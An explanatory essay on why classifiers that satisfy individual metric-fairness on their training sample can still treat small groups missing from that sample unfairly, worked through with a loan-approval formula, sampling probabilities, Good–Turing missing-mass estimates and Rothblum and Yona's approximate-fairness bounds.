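# Why classifiers that are metric-fair on their training data can be unfair to small groups missing from it

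## Fairness as similar treatment, and the difference between a sample and a population

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a person and returns a decision, or the probability of a decision. Banks use classifiers to choose whom to lend to, employers to choose whom to interview, and many US states and localities to help officials decide on bail and parole. Developers usually use a learning algorithm to search for a rule that fits records of past cases, rather than writing one by hand.

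Individual fairness, one of the best-known definitions in algorithmic fairness, requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The requirement applies to every pair of people, but a classifier can meet it for every pair in the training data and still violate it for people missing from that data.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier h to decide which individuals to offer loans. Let x be everything on an applicant's file, such as income, debts and repayment history. The classifier assigns the applicant a number h(x) between 0 and 1, and the bank offers the loan at random with that probability. An applicant with h(x) = 0.9 has a 90% chance of an offer.

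### Comparing people instead of averages

The first formal fairness measures in machine learning compared groups. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, dates them to the mid-2000s. The simplest, statistical parity, requires a bank to approve the same share of women as of men. Others require equal error rates, for example that creditworthy women and creditworthy men be refused at the same rate. These are all forms of group fairness, which equalises an average between named groups.

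Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an equal average can hide treatment that is plainly unfair to individuals. A firm can interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an auditor without trying to invite the strongest, then cite their poor results as grounds for not hiring from that group. Unfairness can also arise without malice. Suppose the strongest students in one community go into engineering and the weaker ones into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. A recruiter who looks for finance graduates everywhere will pick the weaker candidates from that community, even if the recruiter selects the same share of each group. Parity for a whole group also does not protect its subsets. A bank could approve men and women at the same rate while refusing nearly all women over sixty.

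Dwork and colleagues therefore compared people rather than averages. They assumed a function d(x, x') that measures how alike two people are for the decision at hand, with 0 for identical and 1 for wholly different. A classifier is fair, on their definition, if the treatment of any two people differs by no more than the distance between them. The general version covers any number of outcomes and measures the difference in treatment by the statistical distance between two probability distributions. With only two outcomes, offer or no offer, this reduces to a plain difference of probabilities:

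|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair x, x'.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output may not change faster than the input. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, named it perfect metric-fairness to distinguish it from a weaker version that tolerates a small share of unfair pairs.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, by the philosopher Will Fleisher, describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. Wealth is irrelevant to this decision, so the distance between them is about 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives one a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

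The condition also explains why h returns probabilities. If the bank could only answer yes or no, two answers would differ by either 0 or 1, so any two applicants less than a full unit apart would have to get the same answer. In a line of applicants from the safest borrower to the riskiest, each only slightly different from the next, everyone would then have to get the same answer. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) state in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that when people's features vary continuously, without gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition are constant. If h returns probabilities, they can fall gradually from the safest applicant to the riskiest.

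Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which still uses a version of the similar-treatment principle, proves one direction. An approval rate depends only on how many members of a group the bank approves, so the bank can approve one applicant and refuse a near-identical one without changing the rate.

Conversely, Dwork and colleagues showed that a classifier that satisfies their condition can still produce a large gap between groups if the groups differ under d. They describe a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of everybody else. If the metric places low and high scorers at distance 1, a bank can approve every high scorer and no low scorer without violating the condition. It then approves 10% of the minority and 90% of everybody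 else. The largest possible gap equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move people to turn one group's distribution into the other's. When this distance is small, a metric-fair classifier also comes close to statistical parity.

Binns doubts that the two approaches rest on conflicting principles. On this view, they conflict only when people have not said why the groups differ and whether the decision should correct for that difference.

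### What goes into the similarity metric

In most writing on machine learning, a fairness metric is a score of how fair a model is, such as the difference between two approval rates. Metric fairness, however, is named after the similarity metric d. Confusingly, some papers, such as *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), call d itself "the fairness metric".

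Dwork and colleagues did not supply a metric. They expected a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They gave credit scores as an example of a metric already in use. They conceded that justifying access to a suitable metric was among the hardest parts of their framework, and it remains hard. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness* notes that experts can rarely judge every member of a population, and that learning d from observed data is ill-posed without further context.

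A deeper objection is that the metric d already contains the moral judgement that the definition was supposed to provide. Fleisher compares two universities. The first trains a system on its past admissions, and the system learns to prefer white applicants. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds black students back. The second university adds points to black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a prior view about when race may count, which the formula does not provide.

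Lending raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a bank that refuses a black applicant, accepts a white applicant, and points to the black applicant's lower income. Whether the two applicants are alike depends on whether one treats income as a separate fact about a person or as part of what constitutes race.

Researchers disagree about which features the metric d may use. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, defines similarity by non-sensitive features. Fleisher, by contrast, considers the use of sensitive features one of the main attractions of the 2011 proposal, because a metric that ignores race cannot correct for the effects of race. In the experiment in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), crowdworkers see pairs of defendants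 whom a similarity function rates as highly alike, and judge whether the outcomes are fair. If the function that includes race does significantly worse than a baseline without it, the researchers conclude that race should be left out.

Fleisher's argument succeeds against the claim that similar treatment defines fairness. It is weaker against the use of similar treatment as a check on consistency. Once people have made their moral judgements, d records them and the condition exposes decisions that depart from them. Fleisher finds this reply promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists. The problem of people missing from the data is separate, because it arises even if everybody agrees on d.

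### Fair decisions for a fixed list of people

A classifier that gives every applicant to the bank the same probability, say 0.5, passes the test under any metric, because the difference between any two applicants' probabilities is zero. Fleisher gives the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting everyone, which satisfies similar treatment but still wrongs the applicants who would have done well. A constant classifier is also useless to the bank because it does not separate good risks from bad ones, so the bank needs a classifier that is accurate as well as fair.

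Dwork and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem. The bank assigns a loss to each possible decision about each person, and an algorithm looks for the probabilities that minimise the average loss without violating the fairness condition. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.2, and the bank expects to gain 3 units by lending to the first and lose 1 unit by lending to the second. Without the fairness condition, it would lend to them with probabilities of 1 and 0, for an expected gain of 3 units. The condition allows the probabilities to differ by at most 0.2, so the best fair choice is 1 and 0.8, which reduces the expected gain to 2.2 units.

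The same method works for a longer list. Each person adds one unknown, the probability h(x), and each pair adds two inequalities, one for each direction of the difference. The loss and the inequalities are all linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A list of 1,000 applicants gives 1,000 unknowns and 999,000 fairness inequalities.

The solution is a table with one probability for each person on the list. It satisfies the condition for every pair because the program checked every pair. Dwork and colleagues assumed the list contained all the real people concerned, and noted that anyone with only a subsample faces the added challenge of extending the classifier to everyone else.

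Elsewhere in the paper, they describe one way to extend it, which is to give each new person the output of the nearest person who already has one. If everybody has such a neighbour within distance ε, the fairness condition fails by at most 2ε. This doesn't help people who resemble nobody with an existing output. It also requires distances between new people and old ones, and Binns points out that a metric defined only for the people in the training data gives no way to compare them with anyone else.

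### Learning from a sample

A bank that trains a classifier wants a rule for everyone who will ever apply. These people are the population, which learning theorists model as a probability distribution over possible applicants. The bank observes only a sample, a finite set of past applicants whose repayment it knows. The theory assumes that chance alone determined who is in the sample.

The bank also fixes a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers from which the learning algorithm may choose. A simple one contains the linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, where x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, w is a list of weights, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of each number times its weight. As vectors, x and w each have length at most 1, which keeps h(x) between 0 and 1. Each w gives a different classifier, and training means choosing w. Unlike a table, the formula can be applied to people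 the bank has never met.

Generalisation concerns whether a result found on a sample also holds for the population. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample, from the population risk, the average loss on new cases. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Similarly, the fairness gap is the difference between how unfair a classifier is on its sample and on the population.

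For accuracy the gap is usually manageable, because accuracy is an average, and the average over a random sample quickly approaches the population average as the sample grows. If a fixed classifier is tested on 10,000 random applicants, then by Hoeffding's inequality (1963) the chance that its error rate on them differs from its true error rate by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand. Training makes this harder, because the algorithm picks the classifier after looking at the data, and a large class may contain one that does well on that data by luck. The effect is moderate, though. With a million classifiers to choose from, the chance that any of them is off by three points or more is still at most about 3%.

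A group that makes up one ten-thousandth of the population can change the average error by at most one ten-thousandth, however badly the classifier performs on its members. The accuracy estimate therefore stays good even if the sample contains none of them.

Perfect metric fairness must hold for every pair of people, so a single unfair pair anywhere in the population violates it. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, while a town of a million contains about 500 billion, so the bank's sample contains roughly one pair in a million. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people and their decisions are enough to prove a classifier unfair, whoever else is in the population. But half a million fair pairs do not prove it fair, because there may be an unfair pair among the rest. Rothblum and Yona conclude that perfect metric fairness does not, as a rule, generalise from a training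 set to the underlying population.

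## How a classifier can be exactly fair on its training data and unfair to an unseen group

Rothblum and Yona's example of this failure is a classifier that discriminates against a very small group with no members in the training set. They do not work it out in numbers, but a two-feature loan formula is enough to do so.

Suppose the bank describes each applicant by a repayment score s between 0 and 1 and a flag g. The flag is 1 if the applicant's whole credit history is in another country, and 0 otherwise. The bank offers a loan with probability

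h(x) = 0.4 + 0.5s + v·g,

where v is the weight on the flag. Any v from −0.4 to 0.1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a regulator has decided that only the repayment score matters, so that the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores, d(x, x') = |s − s'|.

One applicant in a thousand has a foreign history, and the bank's training data, 1,000 past applicants, happen to include none of them. Every training applicant has g = 0, so the last term is zero and the formula gives 0.4 + 0.5s for any v. Two training applicants whose scores differ by 0.2 get probabilities that differ by 0.1, half of what the metric allows, and all 499,500 pairs of training applicants meet the fairness condition.

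If v is −0.4 instead, the training loss and every comparison between training applicants stay the same. But an applicant with a score of 0.6 and a domestic history gets a loan with probability 0.7, while one with the same score and a foreign history gets it with probability 0.3, even though the distance between them is zero. A weight of 0.1 would also violate the condition, but in favour of the group. Only v = 0 is fair, and the training data gives no reason to choose it over the other values.

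This can happen even if the bank doesn't record group membership. If the members share an unusual combination of ordinary features, a flexible classifier can treat that combination separately. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a small neural network can produce any outputs on a finite list of people, provided it has two weights for each person and one for each feature. So if we add a few imaginary members of the missing group to the bank's list, some network of this kind gives the training applicants fair probabilities and the imaginary members any probabilities we choose.

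### What sets the weight instead

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on data like the training data. Choices that developers make for convenience then determine which of these classifiers they get. In the loan formula, three such choices can set the value of v.

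The bank may use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Since v affects only the penalty, the total is lowest when v is zero.

Without a penalty, the final value of v depends on where training starts. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, goes through the applicants one at a time and changes the weights by a multiple of each applicant's feature values. Every applicant in the sample has a zero in the flag's position, so v never changes. It stays at zero if the bank starts all weights at zero, or at −0.3 if the bank starts them at random and v happens to begin there.

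Finally, an analyst may set the weight by hand, for instance by copying a deduction for foreign histories from an old scorecard. Training on this sample will not correct the deduction, and a fairness check on the sample will not reveal it. A bank could deliberately shut the group out in the same way. Rothblum and Yona call it a "false facade" of fairness when a classifier looks fair on a sample but treats new people unfairly.

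Language models provide a real example of weights that the training data don't affect. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and many models have separate input weights for each token. Developers often build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens never occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that the input weights of such a token shrink towards zero if the developers regularise them, and otherwise stay at their starting values. Across a wide range of models, they typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. These tokens can cause a model to produce garbled or invented text, so weights near zero don't guarantee that a large model will handle a token sensibly.

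D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of random starting values by training ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. For two of the models, the relation between predicted probability and actual disease was nearly the same on those four types but differed markedly on a fifth type that was missing from the training data. Across all ten models, accuracy varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set, by more than sample size would easily explain (p = 0.007). Cameras are not social groups, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than metric fairness, but it shows that models that perform similarly on the categories in their training data can differ on a category missing from it.

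Regularisation sets v to zero, which is fair here only because the metric doesn't depend on the flag. Suppose the regulator decides instead that foreign records leave out some successful repayments, so that a foreign-history applicant with a score of 0.5 is as good a risk as a domestic applicant with a score of 0.7. The distance between these two applicants is now zero, but with v = 0 their probabilities are 0.65 and 0.75. Fairness now requires v = 0.1, but regularisation still sets it to zero.

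### How often a random sample misses a group

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. For the foreign-history applicants, p is 0.1% and m is 1,000, so a bank's sample has about a 37% chance of including none of them.

| Group's share of the population | Chance that 1,000 draws miss it | Chance that 10,000 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one member |
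|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | effectively zero | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, a sample needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction p of the population. Covering many such groups takes a larger sample. Suppose there are 100 separate groups, each 0.1% of the population, which together make up a tenth of it. A sample of 1,000 misses about 37 of them on average. A sample of 2,995 has a 95% chance of including any particular group, but still misses about five on average. The bank would need about 7,600 applicants for a 95% chance of including all 100.

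Unfairness to such a group barely changes the overall share of unfair pairs, just as errors on it barely change average accuracy. In the most extreme case, the metric treats everyone as alike and the bank approves everyone except the group's members. The unfair pairs are then those with one member and one outsider. If the group is a fraction p of the population, these make up 2p(1 − p) of all pairs, or about 0.2% for a group of 0.1%. A standard that allows 1% of pairs to be unfair would pass this classifier, even though 99.9% of comparisons are unfair for each member of the group.

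### Why one member may not be enough

The sample shows a violation only if it contains both a member of the group and a similar enough person outside it. Suppose the bank's sample includes one foreign-history applicant, with a score of 0.9, and v is still −0.4. This applicant gets a loan with probability 0.45, and a domestic applicant with a score of 0.5 gets one with probability 0.65. The probabilities differ by 0.2, which is less than the distance of 0.4 between the applicants, so the pair meets the fairness condition. The foreign-history applicant forms a violating pair only with domestic applicants who score above about 0.63. If the sample contains none, the classifier is still perfectly fair on it.

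How much this matters depends on how common the similar outsiders are. If they make up 0.1% of the population, as the group does, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one member of the group, but only a 40% chance of including both a group member and a similar outsider.

Detecting unfairness also depends on which pairs of people in the sample are compared. For their theory of approximate fairness, Rothblum and Yona split the sample into separate pairs, comparing each person with just one other. This makes the comparisons statistically independent, which simplifies the proofs, and they note that using all pairs would not make the guarantee converge faster. But in a sample of 1,000 people, it reduces the number of comparisons from 499,500 to 500. Suppose the sample contains only one member of a group, and a tenth of the population is similar enough to that person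 to reveal unfair treatment. Checking all pairs will almost certainly find it, while checking only the separate pairs has about a 10% chance.

In a simple model, one close comparison can help a whole group. Suppose a foreign-history applicant with a score of 0.7 is compared with a domestic applicant with a score of 0.6. The fairness condition for this pair forces the weight v, which all foreign-history applicants share, to lie between −0.15 and 0.05. A more flexible classifier could treat this one applicant well and the others badly.

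Including a single member of the group in the training data can even make matters worse if the data has no close comparison for that person. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) points out that when a sample contains one example of a subpopulation, a learning algorithm has to memorise that example's outcome to fit it. In the loan formula, if only one applicant has a foreign history, that applicant's outcome decides the terms for everyone else with a foreign history. The loss is smallest when v is −0.4 if the applicant defaulted, and when v is 0.1 if they repaid.

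### Estimating how much of the population is missing

The bank can use (1 − p)^m only for groups it has already thought of. For the rest, statisticians can estimate the missing mass, which is the total share of the population that belongs to types with no example in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

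Suppose the bank sorts its applicants into types by occupation, region and kind of credit history. It can estimate the share of the population that belongs to types missing from its sample by dividing the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 30 of the 1,000 applicants are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 3%.

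The estimate works because removing a random applicant from the sample and treating them as a newcomer imitates the arrival of a new applicant. The removed applicant's type is missing from the other 999 only if they were its sole example, which has a 30 in 1,000 chance. A type with population share p contributes p(1 − p)^(m−1) to the expected value of the estimate and p(1 − p)^m to the expected missing mass. These are almost the same when p is small. Summed over all types, they differ by at most 1/m, an earlier result cited in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017).

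Rajaraman and colleagues calculated that the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/m in the worst case, which for 1,000 applicants means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. They also proved that no other method can bring the worst case below about 0.25/m, or 1.6 points. An estimate of 3% is therefore a useful warning, but an estimate of zero does not rule out unfairness by the bank.

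Firm guarantees are looser still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same method to facts in a language model's training text, quotes a 2003 bound by McAllester and Ortiz. With 1,000 draws, the bound puts the estimate within 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. To get within 0.1 points, the size of the foreign-history group, the bank would need about 26 million applicants. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every possible population, including those with huge numbers of very rare types. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that nothing is missing, and notes that without assumptions about the population, no estimator of the missing mass is consistent, meaning that its relative error need not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

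The answer also depends on how finely we divide people. With only two types, the bank will almost certainly have seen both, but with enough detail every applicant is unique and the estimate is 100%. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,994 American communities, each described by 18 yes-or-no sensitive attributes, such as those concerning race and immigration. These attributes allow 262,144 subgroups, but only 1,180 appear in the data. Since those 1,180 subgroups share 1,994 communities, at least 366 of them must contain a single community. If the communities were random draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be at least 18%. Kim and colleagues conclude that with limited data there is no hope of guaranteeing fairness for every subgroup.

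Even with a perfect estimate of the missing mass, the bank would not know who is missing or how the classifier treats them. If v is zero, the classifier does not harm the foreign-history applicants, even though they are missing from the sample.

### Groups that the data source leaves out

These calculations assume random draws, but real datasets are rarely collected that way. If the data source excludes a group, no sample from it, however large, will include that group.

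In *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, Balashankar and Lees (2019) found no single women, as they read its codes, in the German Credit dataset, a standard test set of 1,000 people. If single women were even 1% of the relevant population, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them about once in 23,000 tries. Chance is therefore not a believable explanation, and the more likely cause is how the cases were selected or coded. A model might still treat single women correctly by default, as the loan formula does when v is zero, although nobody could confirm it from these data. Balashankar and Lees's claim that no model, however complex, can achieve full fairness here is therefore too strong for metric fairness.

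A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so its records contain outcomes only for applicants it approved. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, note that bail has the same problem, since only defendants whom a court releases can fail to appear. They studied classifiers adjusted on such records to give creditworthy members of two groups equal chances of approval. If past loan officers were harsher towards one group, the members they approved were unusually strong applicants, and a cut-off that looks fair for them is too high for the group as a whole.

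Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged class with fewer bank accounts and more late payments. They kept the outcomes only for applicants whom a simulated past policy had approved. The adjusted classifier was fair on the approved applicants, but on the full population it was harsher than necessary on the disadvantaged class at every setting they tried. The result concerns group fairness, and the disadvantaged class was under-represented rather than absent. When data on the full population are available, Kallus and Zhou can correct for the distortion by giving more weight to the kinds of people whom the old policy rarely approved. That remedy needs at least a few such people in the records, so it cannot work for applicants with a foreign history if the old policy refused all of them.

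The groups involved can be large. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a report of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record at the end of 2020. Another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. A random sample of 1,000 adults would almost certainly include some adults with no record, but a bank that builds its training data from credit records leaves them all out. If its classifier has a flag for "no credit record", that flag is zero throughout the training data, and its weight is as arbitrary as v. A held-out test set drawn from the same records would also leave these adults out.

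People who work with a dataset may not know what its source leaves out. The bureau had estimated in 2015 that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010. Its staff later discovered that their panel of credit records omitted everyone whose file contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. After they corrected this and a smaller error in the opposite direction, the figure fell to 5.8%. The panel sampled one in every 48 records, which amounts to millions of people, but a Good–Turing estimate would not have revealed the omission because it relies on types that appear once in the sample, and the omitted records could not appear at all.

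## Allowing a small share of unfair pairs: what carries over to the population and who is left out

Perfect metric fairness does not carry over from a sample to the population, so Rothblum and Yona looked for a weaker condition that does. They allowed a small share of pairs to be unfair, just as standard learning theory requires a classifier to be accurate on most people rather than on everyone.

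### The relaxed definition

Draw two people, x and x', at random from the population. A classifier h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ] ≤ α.

The slack γ is the amount by which the difference between a pair's predictions may exceed the pair's distance before the pair counts as unfair, and α is the largest share of pairs that may be unfair. Setting both to zero gives perfect metric fairness.

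Suppose a regulator chooses γ = 0.05 and α = 1%. Two applicants at distance 0.2 then count as an unfair pair only if their loan probabilities differ by more than 0.25. Up to 1% of random pairs can exceed their limits by any amount.

The loan formula with v = −0.4, which cuts the probability of every foreign-history applicant by 0.4, easily meets this standard. If repayment scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a foreign-history applicant forms an unfair pair with about 66% of domestic applicants on average. But only one applicant in a thousand has a foreign history, so these unfair pairs make up 0.13% of all pairs.

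### Why the relaxed condition carries over

Rothblum and Yona's Theorem 1.3 concerns a hypothesis class with Rademacher complexity r/√m on a sample of m people. It states that a sample of order

m ≈ r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² · ε_γ²)

is large enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair on the sample is (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-approximately metric-fair on the population.

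Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random noise. We label each of n people +1 or −1 by a coin toss, then find the classifier in the class with the highest average of label times output. The complexity is the expected value of that highest average. A class that can produce any outputs between 0 and 1 can give 1 to everyone labelled +1 and 0 to everyone else, so its complexity is 1/2 for any sample size. For linear predictors whose weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√n, which shrinks as the sample grows.

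The proof uses only the separate, independent pairs described earlier. If the bank had fixed its classifier before seeing the sample, the share of unfair pairs in the sample would estimate the share in the population, as in an opinion poll.

Since the bank did not fix its classifier in advance, it needs a bound that covers the whole class at once. By a standard theorem, with high probability, the sample and population averages differ by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the class, plus a small term for chance, for every function in a class at once. Here, the bank must average the violation, which is 1 if a pair exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise, rather than h itself. A tiny change in h can flip a violation from 0 to 1, so even a simple class of classifiers may have a complicated class of violations.

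To avoid this problem, Rothblum and Yona replace the jump with a slope. Their function is 0 for pairs that exceed their distance by γ or less, then rises linearly with slope G until it reaches 1 at γ + 1/G. With γ = 0.05 and G = 20, a pair that exceeds its distance by 0.075 counts as half a violation, and a pair that exceeds it by 0.1 counts as a full violation. A small change in h now changes the violation by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The complexity of the violations is therefore at most a constant times G times the complexity of the class, plus a term that also shrinks as the sample grows.

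The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. In the population, the share of pairs that exceed their distance by more than γ + 1/G is at most the average of the sloped function, because the function equals 1 for all of those pairs.
2. The population average of the sloped function is at most its sample average plus an error Δ, by the standard theorem.
3. The sample average is at most the share of sample pairs that exceed their distance by more than γ, because the function is 0 for all the others.

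So the population's share of unfair pairs can be larger than the sample's by up to Δ, and this bound holds only if we allow an extra slack of 1/G. The bank can choose the slope G. A larger G reduces the extra slack but increases Δ, which is proportional to G/√m. Setting 1/G = ε_γ and requiring Δ ≤ ε_α gives the sample size in the theorem. The required sample grows without limit as either ε_γ or ε_α approaches zero, so no finite sample is enough to guarantee perfect fairness by this argument.

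### How large a sample the theorem requires

Theorem 1.3 leaves out the constants, but Rothblum and Yona's Corollary 2.13 gives them for linear predictors:

Δ = 2G · (4 + 4√2·√(CM) + 17·√ln(4/δ)) / √(m − 1),

where C bounds the weights and M the features. If C = M = 1 and the bank wants 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05, the bracket comes to about 45.2 and Δ to about 90.5·G/√(m − 1). With slacks of 0.1 in both α and γ, the bank would need about 82 million examples. If it wants slacks of 0.01 in α and 0.05 in γ, it would need about 33 billion, four times the number of people alive.

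These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so fewer may be enough. The confidence term makes up 35.6 of the 45.2 in the bracket. It is large because the proof estimates the complexity of the class from the sample, which is unnecessary for linear predictors because a bound on their complexity is already available. The proof also doubles the complexity each time it applies a function with a limited slope, which a sharper standard result avoids. Without either step, the calculation for the linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 gives about 47,000 examples instead of 82 million.

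The last column of the table gives the number of people needed to check a single classifier on fresh data, by Hoeffding's inequality. This check needs no extra slack in γ.

| Slack in α | Slack in γ | Corollary 2.13 | Same argument, sharper constants | One fixed classifier, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 82 million | 47,000 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.3 billion | 700,000 | 1,200 |
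| 0.01 | 0.05 | 33 billion | 17 million | 30,000 |

Even the sharper figures are large enough to cover the worst classifier in the class on the worst population, so a bank could often use less data than they require. But it could not then cite the theorem as evidence that its own classifier is fair.

### Who is left out

Rothblum and Yona write that an approximately metric-fair classifier, which may treat a share α of pairs unfairly, "no longer holds any guarantee for any single individual". By their Claim 2.7, however, if the product of two shares α₁ and α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people are in unfair pairs with more than a share α₂ of the population. For α = 1%, at most 10% of people are in unfair pairs with more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% are in unfair pairs with more than half.

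The proof is by contradiction. If more than a share α₁ of people each had unfair comparisons with more than a share α₂ of the population, a random pair would be unfair with probability above α₁·α₂, and so above α.

The value of α also determines how large a group the bank can mistreat completely. If the bank treats a fraction p of the population arbitrarily compared with everyone else, at most 2p(1 − p) of all pairs are unfair, as before. With α = 1%, the bank can therefore do this to up to about 0.5% of the population, or 5,000 people in a city of a million.

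The group can be larger if few outsiders are similar to its members under the metric. If the group is a share p of the population and these outsiders are a share q, the unfair pairs are a share 2pq of all pairs, so the largest unprotected group is a share α/(2q) of the population. With α = 1% and q = 5%, the bank can treat a group of 10% arbitrarily compared with all the similar outsiders. Claim 2.7 alone only limits the group to 20%, because it does not use that each unfair pair affects both a member and an outsider.

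In these calculations, α is the share of unfair pairs allowed in the population, including the slack ε_α. A bank with no unfair pairs in a sample of 82 million would have a guarantee of only α = 10%, so it could still treat a group of about 5% of the population arbitrarily compared with everyone else. Ruling this out for the foreign-history applicants, who are 0.1% of the population, would require α below 0.2%. With a slack of 0.05 in γ, Corollary 2.13 would then require about 820 billion examples, and the version with sharper constants about 435 million. By comparison, about 3,000 random applicants are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

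### Does the guarantee protect every large group?

Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that small groups may face discrimination and that this is a serious problem in some settings. They defend their guarantee on the grounds that it covers every large enough group, without anyone having to name the group in advance. Other methods protect only the groups on a fixed list.

One advantage is that nobody needs to know that people with foreign credit histories are a group, or to record who belongs to it. The guarantee also covers groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as older women in one region, and groups that people recognise only after the bank has trained its classifier. If members of a group resemble most of the population under d, then at α = 1% the bank cannot treat them arbitrarily once they make up more than about 1% of the population.

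The defence is weaker when the metric places most people far apart. Rothblum and Yona describe a group much larger than α as protected in the sense that its members are, on average, treated similarly to similar outsiders. Suppose a bank offers 20 equally common kinds of loan, and the metric puts applicants for the same kind at distance 0 and applicants for different kinds at distance 1. A minority makes up 10% of the applicants for each kind. The bank refuses everyone in the minority and approves everyone else. A random pair is unfair if both applicants want the same kind of loan (5% probability) and exactly one of them belongs to the minority (18% probability). Only 0.9% of pairs are therefore unfair, so the classifier passes at α = 1%, even though the minority is ten times as large as α and every comparison between one of its members and a similar outsider is unfair.

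With 50 kinds of loan, the bank could refuse half of all applicants, approve the other half, and still pass, because only 2% of pairs are comparable. Half of those are unfair, which is 1% of all pairs.

Claim 2.7 remains true in these examples because it concerns the share of unfair pairs among all pairs in the population, rather than among pairs of similar people. A regulator who knows the metric could avoid the problem by drawing only pairs of applicants for the same kind of loan. In the example with 20 kinds, 18% of those pairs are unfair. For metrics without such clear categories, the regulator would have to decide how similar two people must be to count as comparable, and would need enough data to find such pairs.

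The slack γ also weakens the protection of large groups. If γ is 0.05 and the bank lowers every woman's loan probability by 0.05, the reduction alone makes no pair unfair, even though women are half of the population.

### Finding a fair and accurate classifier

Theorem 1.3 applies to any classifier the bank finds, but it does not provide a way to find one. The bank wants the most accurate predictor with at most a share α of unfair pairs in the sample. Computers can solve this kind of problem efficiently if the set of allowed predictors is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two allowed predictors is also allowed. This set isn't convex, because two allowed predictors may treat different pairs unfairly, and a mixture of them may treat both sets of pairs unfairly and so exceed α.

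Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average size of the violations instead of their number. For each pair in the sample, the size is

max(0, |h(x) − h(x')| − d(x, x')),

and its average over the pairs may not exceed a limit τ. For linear predictors this constraint is convex, so an algorithm can find the most accurate predictor in polynomial time. It also limits the number of unfair pairs. If the average violation is at most τ, then at most a share τ/γ of pairs can exceed their distance by more than γ. The bank can guarantee α = 1% and γ = 0.05 on the sample by setting τ to their product, 0.0005.

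This limit can reduce accuracy. It is much stricter than the regulator's standard, so the algorithm may reject accurate predictors that the regulator would accept. Rothblum and Yona prove only that the predictor the algorithm chooses is about as accurate as the best one that meets a tighter standard, which in this example allows fewer than 0.05% of pairs to be unfair.

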